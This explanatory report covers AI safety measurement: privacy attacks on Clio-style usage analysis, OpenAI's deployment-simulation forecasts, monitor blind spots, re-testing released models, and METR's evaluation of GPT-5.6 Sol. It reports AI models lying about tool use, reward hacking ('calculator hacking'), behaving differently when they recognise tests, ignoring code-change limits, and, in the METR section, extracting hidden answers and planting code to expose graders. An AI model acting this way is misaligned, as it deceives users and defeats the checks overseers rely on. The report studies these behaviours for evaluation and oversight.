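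In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used their own copy of Clio to test whether an attacker could learn a person's disease from its group descriptions. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat, and simulated an attacker who knew the person's age, sex and one symptom and could plant conversations in the sample. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, the attacker identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the age, sex and symptom alone. An attacker who answered only when a group description named a disease gave an answer in 17% of cases and was always right.

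The attack became much harder in larger samples. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious attacker succeeded in only 2% of cases, despite knowing five symptoms. But across all the models tested, Clio's final check approved all 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half the best possible score. Its stated reason was that age, sex and common symptoms identify nobody, which is true of each alone but not of all of them together.

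In August 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reported that specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data it was about to publish, and had failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes. But the specialists acted as outsiders with access only to the published data. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates in advance and most planted conversations would not be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know the study's design, and that malicious groups already send conversations in bulk.

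One study probably poses little risk to any one person. Suppose Claude has 100 million conversations during a study that samples 250,000, or one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's own conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. But sampling offers no protection if a company runs such a system on all its traffic.

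### A mathematical guarantee and its price

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Let *M* be an analysis that includes some randomness, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets of conversations that differ only in that one of them includes Dan's. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

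A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Apart from that allowance, including Dan's conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely if ε is 0.1, 2.7 times if ε is 1, and 148 times if ε is 5.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts their members. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes each group using only its most common keywords. One conversation can change at most five of these counts, so the guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions.

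This protection hides many of the topics an analyst is looking for. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania recovered 72% of the topics that a version of Clio without the guarantee had found. With the strictest, it recovered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee, with a total ε of about 5 when the ε of each part is added up.

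Privacy protections interfere most with finding unknown uses. Urania can build its keyword list from the conversations themselves, but it has to leave out words that only a few people used, since those words could expose them. A new use that needs a new word may therefore never appear in its results. A fixed list of categories is also safer than Clio's free descriptions, as Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge, because a label chosen in advance can't repeat someone's secret. Clio's models write their own descriptions, which lets them reveal a use nobody listed but also lets them include private information.

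Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If one user has ten conversations in the sample, the limit on what they reveal together is ten times ε, the limit for a single conversation. Liu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee protects only the published summaries, while the company still holds the conversations.

### What technical protections leave open

Consent depends largely on what the company tells people and what choices it gives them. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic took Claude Code conversations only from consumers who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It doesn't mention this condition for conversations from Claude's website. It left business customers out of the pilot, so an employee using a company account had more protection than Dan. A developer could let every user opt out, but the sample would then be less representative.

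Anthropic already uses conversation records for several purposes. When it uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They need this to stop a spammer, but it means that the promise on the help page doesn't cover every use of Clio. Willison quotes a speaker from Anthropic as saying that the company looks at the topics people discuss and then hires people to write training data about them. Anthropic also tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their own use of Claude. Each purpose may be reasonable, but a person who accepted the first hasn't necessarily accepted the others.

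Clio's published groups would do little to help an official find a particular person, since they don't list accounts and Clio doesn't support analysis by location. The enforcement version is more worrying because it groups conversations by meaning and links them to accounts. This would make it much easier to answer a government request for every account that had discussed avoiding military service. Anthropic restricts who can see these results, but a court can override a company's internal rules. Privacy experts raised the issue of government access when Anthropic consulted them, though Tamkin and colleagues don't explain how the company would respond to a court order for this data. The surest protection is to delete the links to accounts, and the conversations themselves, as soon as they are no longer needed for an investigation.

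Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio may seem invasive and make users trust Anthropic less. They respond by being open about the system, which is fairer than secrecy but may also make some people speak less freely. They do not report measuring whether people changed what they asked. A developer could check by comparing the share of conversations about health, debt or the law before and after announcing a system like Clio. If that share fell, the developer would have lost some of the conversations it most needed to learn from.

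## Measuring unwanted behaviour and predicting it for the next model

Grouping conversations shows a developer what people use a model for. Before replacing that model, the developer also needs to know how often the new one will misbehave. Ordinary safety tests predict this poorly because testers choose prompts that are likely to make a model misbehave. A model that fails 5% of those prompts might fail one real user in a thousand or one in a million.

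Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more direct method at OpenAI. They took past conversations between people and one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They call this *deployment simulation*.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose that OpenAI wants to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. An invented user, Ana, once asked GPT-5.2 to suggest a city for a holiday, then to find a hotel, and then to work out the total cost. The method has five steps:

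1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent traffic. If they pick Ana's third message, they keep the conversation up to that point (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. Regenerate the next reply. GPT-5.4 reads the prefix, including GPT-5.2's two earlier replies, and writes its own answer about the cost.
3. Search for new faults. An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
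4. Estimate prevalence. The researchers add any new faults to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each fault, and count. If the grader finds harassment in 73 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 36.5 per 100,000.
5. Check against real traffic. After the release, the same graders label GPT-5.4's real replies. The researchers can then see whether their list lacked an important fault, whether each fault became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

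In the study, *r*(X→Y) is the rate of a fault when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore *r*(5.4→5.2).

Each replay produces only one new reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But a fault like the Bing chatbot's, which built up over a long conversation, may depend on a model's own earlier replies, and in a replay those come from the old model.

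### Which conversations and which faults

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after a program had removed identifying details. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all from the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from OpenAI's staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming interface and Codex, so the rates describe only part of what OpenAI's models do.

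The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working on it in the background. GPT-5 graded the replies, and for the deceptive faults it could also read the model's hidden reasoning. A false statement counted as a "fabricated fact" only if the reasoning indicated that the model knew it was false.

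The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they first looked at the real rates. The results therefore couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

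After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they used for comparison. They corrected both, although this made their method look worse.

### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest prediction is whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared forecasts from deployment simulation with those from Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used in its release decisions. The test consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the content faults. Across three releases, the real rate of one of these faults rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

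Three of the six errors with Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. It's fair to count these as errors, since a test that every model passes can't predict an increase in unwanted behaviour. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts would be right in 7 of 10 cases and the other method in 9 of 10. If small changes count too, the totals are 16 of 27 and 20 of 27.

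A forum post with the same title as the study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% and 54% as results for GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 cases come from that model. Deployment simulation was right in all four, and Challenging Prompts was right in two.

### Predicting the rate

The table gives eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

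| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
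| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results, became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the real rate. The researchers expected fabricated facts to fall by half, but they rose. They also expected replies that encourage emotional reliance to fall slightly, but these more than doubled. Across all three releases, the typical (median) forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

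A developer could make a forecast with no simulation at all by assuming that every rate will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than this assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* with

loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

where *N* is the number of real replies examined and *K* is the number that had the fault. The loss is lower when the forecast made the observed count more likely. Deployment simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average loss was slightly higher. The statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.66, when support for the method would have required a value below 0.05.

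This score gives the most weight to common faults, and two of them largely decided the result. Deployment simulation would have come out ahead if the score had excluded fabricated facts, and much further behind if it had excluded lying about tools. Because the result depends so much on these two faults, the comparison is only weak evidence that deployment simulation is useless, but it is no evidence that the method helps.

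The researchers point out that their forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. However, this division favours their method in the first group, because the assumption of no change has to be wrong there by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer also can't know before release which faults will be in that group.

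Deployment simulation estimated the rates of 6 of 9 faults more accurately than Challenging Prompts did. The *p*-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the results.

All these rates also depend on the graders. If a grader wrongly labels the same share of harmless replies as harassment before and after release, the forecast and the observed rate will agree, and both will be too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, describes a mistake of this kind in the Challenging Prompts test. GPT-5.5 seemed to have become worse on hate because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

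### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast in the table is for calculator hacking, the only new fault the researchers know of from this period. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked how much Ana's hotel cost, the model might enter "4 × 120" in the browser and then answer as though it had looked up the price.

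OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developer wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the fault as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model may have gained by not having to give citations.

GPT-5.1 showed a new fault, calculator hacking, when it continued old GPT-5 conversations, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging because a replay can reveal a fault that never occurred in the original conversations. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit. It also had the highest rate of any deceptive fault in the study, so this one success doesn't show how many rarer faults the audit would miss.

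The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new fault. The researchers conclude that any new fault the audit missed occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. They would expect a fault at that rate to appear 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of it appearing fewer than ten times. To reach this limit, they assume that the audit catches every fault that appears at least ten times.

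A test in the GPT-5.5 system card suggests that this may be too optimistic. OpenAI removed one known fault at a time from the instructions of a monitor for coding agents, to test whether it would still notice that fault. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases (level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4) as at least level 2, but fewer than half as level 3. At the time, staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, so they could have overlooked many serious cases of an unfamiliar fault. The audit from the ChatGPT study is a different system with the same difficulty.

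The forecast rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the fault had first appeared with GPT-5.4, a replay of 200,000 conversations at the forecast rate would have contained three or four cases, while the same amount of real traffic would have contained about 70. An audit that needed ten cases to detect the fault could therefore have missed it before release.

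To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. This divides the error into two parts:

forecast / observed rate = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / observed rate]

The first part comes from differences between the old and new conversations, and the second from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. The first never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the second must have been at least eightfold for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since corrected. Using conversations from the last few weeks before a release might reduce the first part too, because the rates of many faults varied considerably from week to week even with the same model.

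### Whether a replay looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. To check for this recognition, the researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour, and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how it is being supervised or scored.

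| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests for deception and cheating | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a mathematics exam hardly matters, because a model has little reason to hide anything in one. The results for deception and cheating are more worrying, because a model might behave honestly only when it recognises that it is being tested.

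By these measures, replayed conversations look much like real ones. Commenters on the forum post discuss why GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested even less often in replays than in real conversations. One reply suggests that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, prompt such remarks in both settings.

This result has two limits. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, whereas a new model would read another model's replies and might treat them as unusual. The advantage also doesn't apply to every existing test, because OpenAI takes many of its tests, including Challenging Prompts, from real conversations and says that these don't have the same problem.

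### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder with agents, because each reply may depend on hundreds of actions. If an old coding agent deleted a file, a new agent can't work on the same task unless somebody restores the file. An untested model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, imitate the agent's tools. When the new agent ran a command or opened a web page, GPT-5.4 produced the result. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code instead of guessing their results.

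They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them, about what guessing would produce. But the judge and the imitator were the same model and may share blind spots, and the researchers had improved the imitator's instructions by testing it against this kind of judge.

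A better check is to compare the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own old sessions, OpenAI says the simulated rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The GPT-5.5 system card used the method to compare the two models and found GPT-5.5 slightly worse in several categories. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor, and both models reached the second-highest level of severity in 0.01% of cases.

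A more realistic simulation doesn't necessarily change the measured rate. In separate work from Anthropic's Fellows Program, researchers gave an automated tester real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of its tests that passed as real rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' cheating rate didn't change significantly.

### Using public conversations instead

Outsiders who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously. Anthropic's outside research groups used WildChat to try out their questions.

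Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted rates of unwanted behaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have less of a given fault, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful to someone with no other data, but would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

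Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the conversations were at least a year and a half older than the model. But 5% of predictions were wrong by more than about 11-fold, and the errors were much larger for faults connected with agents. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

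Outsiders usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error for deceptive faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions of concealed uncertainty worsened most, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

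A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. The two methods may both be measuring common faults, such as invented facts, in which case neither ranking is strong evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from OpenAI, its own developer. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

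### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used replay to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It compared a simulation using the new model with one using GPT-5.5, rather than with real traffic, so that errors affecting both simulations equally would cancel out. OpenAI predicted about 40% more forbidden sexual content (from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%) and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It expected no other significant changes in forbidden or harmful content. Separate evaluations of coding tasks found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, though the rates were still low.

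OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the typical simulated rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one. This suggests that the simulation had become more realistic since GPT-5.4, but it doesn't test a forecast. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, but said it couldn't fairly check them against the real rates because it had changed the simulation too much since then. The fifth step, which would expose a bad forecast, was therefore missing for GPT-5.5. A developer could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation and graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them.

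The evidence for the method's accuracy still comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the results without an independent check. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat experiments. They could check the forecasts only if OpenAI published the real rates, and could repeat the main study only with access to private conversations.

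### What a replay can't contain

A replay can reveal only faults that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could detect faults as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that rare could still occur 13,000 times a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but they say developers still need tests aimed at rare dangers.

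Replay also misses whatever the developer leaves out of the sample. AkiraBot's spam, for example, went through OpenAI's programming interface, which this study excluded.

A larger sample of old conversations can't solve the problem of new uses. People had little reason to ask a text-only chatbot to tidy their folders or answer their email, so its conversations contain few such requests. If the next model can do these things, people will start asking, and the replay will have shown almost nothing about how it handles them. The GPT-5 models were similar enough that differences between old and new conversations caused fairly small errors, but Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model has very different tools or abilities. A developer in that position could release the model to a small group of users first and measure its faults in the conversations they start.

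## Testing a released model again

Conversation records can't show whether an old test result, such as a model's failure to break into a computer network, still holds. The model, its harness and the number of attempts that people can afford may all have changed since the test.

### When to test again

| Trigger | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports a new ability | Somebody succeeded where the testers failed or never tried | The reported task |
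| A better harness or prompting technique | The same model can now do more | Dangerous tasks that the model came closest to completing |
| New tools | The model can act where it could only advise | Tasks that need those tools |
| Further training | The parameters have changed | The full set of tests, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests |
| A large fall in price | Users can afford more attempts and longer runs | The same tasks with a larger budget |
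| Elapsed time | Small improvements have added up | A short, fixed set of tasks with the best current harness |

A fall in price is easy to overlook because the model and its harness stay the same. Suppose one attempt at a task costs $50 and succeeds 1% of the time. Someone with $1,000 can make 20 attempts, which gives an 18% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $5, the same $1,000 pays for 200 attempts, and the chance rises to 87%.

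Testing at regular intervals catches gradual improvements that are each too small to justify a new test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, called for a full assessment of new and existing models once six months' worth of fine-tuning, better prompting and other elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of these improvements. The other trigger for a full assessment was a gain on automated tests equivalent to using at least four times as much training compute.

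The interval was originally three months. Anthropic extended it in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the shorter interval made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. A developer can reduce this conflict by running a short test often and a full one only when the short one shows a change. Version 2.2 of the policy used two such stages. But a short test of programming skill, for example, won't detect that a model has become better at chemistry.

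### From a user's report to a result

Suppose a user posts that a released model found a security flaw in a small program and wrote code to exploit it. Testers can investigate in six steps:

1. Reproduce the report. They ask the user for the exact prompt, model version, settings and tools, and how many attempts it took. A few failures prove little. If the model succeeds 15% of the time, five attempts in a row will all fail 44% of the time.
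2. Fix the prompts and the scoring. The testers can try out different wordings on practice programs. Before they start counting, they write down the prompts, the time limit and what counts as success.
3. Repeat the task. Twenty attempts at the user's program show how reliably the model exploits that program. To learn whether it can exploit others, the testers need other programs, preferably unpublished ones whose flaws it can't have memorised.
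4. Try earlier models with the same prompts and harness. If an older model can do it too, users may have had the ability for a year, and the developer should search a year of records for misuse.
5. Repeat the test with the strongest harness available.
6. Compare the result with the level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model.

Say the model succeeds in 3 of 20 new attempts, or 15%. The testers shouldn't add the user's own success as a twenty-first attempt, because the user would hardly have reported a failure. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 38%. Its lower end is the rate *p* at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

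Σ C(20, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *i*) = 0.025, summed from *i* = 3 to 20

The upper end of the interval is the success rate at which three or fewer successes in 20 attempts would occur only 2.5% of the time. With 30 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 10% to 21%.

Suppose that a newer model succeeds in three of 20 attempts at a task, and an earlier model fails all 20. The testers need more attempts before they can conclude that the ability is new. If the two models were equally capable and the three successes fell at random among the 40 attempts, all three would come from the newer model about 12% of the time.

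Developers should compare the whole interval with the threshold. If a developer had decided that a 25% success rate calls for stronger safeguards, a result of 15% with an interval that reaches 38% wouldn't rule out a breach. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sensibly required the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

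Real thresholds are rarely percentages. For example, one threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide how much success on a test counts as significant help, and should decide before seeing the score.

### A fixed setup and a strong one

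Steps 4 and 5 need different setups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks progress in hacking with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this keeps results comparable across models but understates what they can do. The six longest tasks would each take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

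A fixed setup like this is right for working out when an ability appeared. For the strongest setup, testers under version 2.2 were to consider what a realistic attacker could add with a better harness, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They were also to use models without safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability.

Companies don't always meet this standard. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several attempts. Users had known about chain-of-thought prompting for four years by then. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

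### What ten attempts can establish

In April 2026, AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack. In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of the model.

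| Version of Mythos Preview | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The number of completed attacks doubled from three to six, but luck could explain this. If the two versions were equally capable and the nine successes were spread at random across the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them 18% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so that many attempts could use over four billion tokens for each version.

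The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never did. AISI concluded that a later version of a model can change estimates of its abilities without a new model release. This is a good reason to test again after further training, though there were too few attempts here to measure the improvement precisely.

Ten attempts were enough to show that the first version could take over the network in the simulation, because it succeeded three times and a 32-step takeover doesn't happen by accident. Its exact success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

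Ten failures would establish much less, but testers can learn more from failed attempts by counting the steps completed in each. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A developer can treat a rising average from one version to the next as a warning before any version completes the whole attack.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Repeating the same test also eventually stops being informative. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's other set every time, even with the token limit, so those tasks can't be used to measure further improvement.

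### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even a careful count of a model's successes depends on how success is defined. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to get a better score. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would run on its work.

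METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A smaller example shows why the rule matters. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, of which 3 succeed honestly, 4 succeed by cheating and 13 fail. Its success rate is 15% if cheating counts as failure, 35% if it counts as success, and 19% (3 of 16) if the testers leave the cheating out. Leaving it out skews the result by removing the tasks on which the model cheated most. In METR's case, this left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

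Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the work as intended, though it may underestimate a model that could have succeeded honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success measures how often the model got the desired result by any means. Even for hacking, where breaking rules is the point, a success of this kind may not carry over to a real target, because a bug in METR's test environment may not exist there. Testers should report the number of cheating attempts alongside the score, and read the longest ones to see what the model achieved.

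METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's rules, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication because it contained confidential information. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

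The cheating rate may change from one test to the next. METR found the rate higher than for any public model it had tested with the same harness, but thinks the prompts and task wording also affect it. If a developer repeats an old test with clearer instructions and gets a different score, the model may have cheated less without becoming less capable.

### What company policies require after release

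Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. For each model, the report must include evaluations of its abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and the company's assessment of the remaining risk. It must also describe important changes in safeguards since the last report.

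Anthropic also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has to publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as those from automated AI research.

These rules ensure that an old model's risks are reviewed at least twice a year. But the rules for the reports set no limit on how old the evaluations can be, and a new prompting technique doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to test an existing model again. Version 2.2 was more specific, since it called for a new test after six months of accumulated improvements and gave instructions on elicitation. However, a fixed trigger can lead to a hurried test, which was Anthropic's complaint about the three-month interval.

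OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its public account of how it meets new legal requirements, is less definite. It says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment, which permits a new assessment without setting when one is due. An assessment can draw on monitoring after release, outside research, lessons from other deployed models and investigations of serious incidents. According to OpenAI (2026), the company's internal practices go further than the law requires and are still based on its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers abilities that could lead to severe harm.

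Someone judging either company's monitoring could ask when each released model was last tested, what harness and budget were used, and what has improved since. Even a Risk Report published last week may rely on a test that predates the tools customers now use.

### Models that learn while in use

All of this assumes that a model stays the same between updates. In *continual learning*, a model's parameters change while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that an evaluation of such a model gradually goes out of date, because the model people are using is no longer the one that was tested.

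Learning that changes a model's parameters differs from the memory that chatbots already have. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, it looks up stored text, which the company can delete. If a model learns something harmful by changing its parameters, researchers don't know how to remove it reliably. The parameters that hold its skills also hold its safety training, so new learning could overwrite some of that training.

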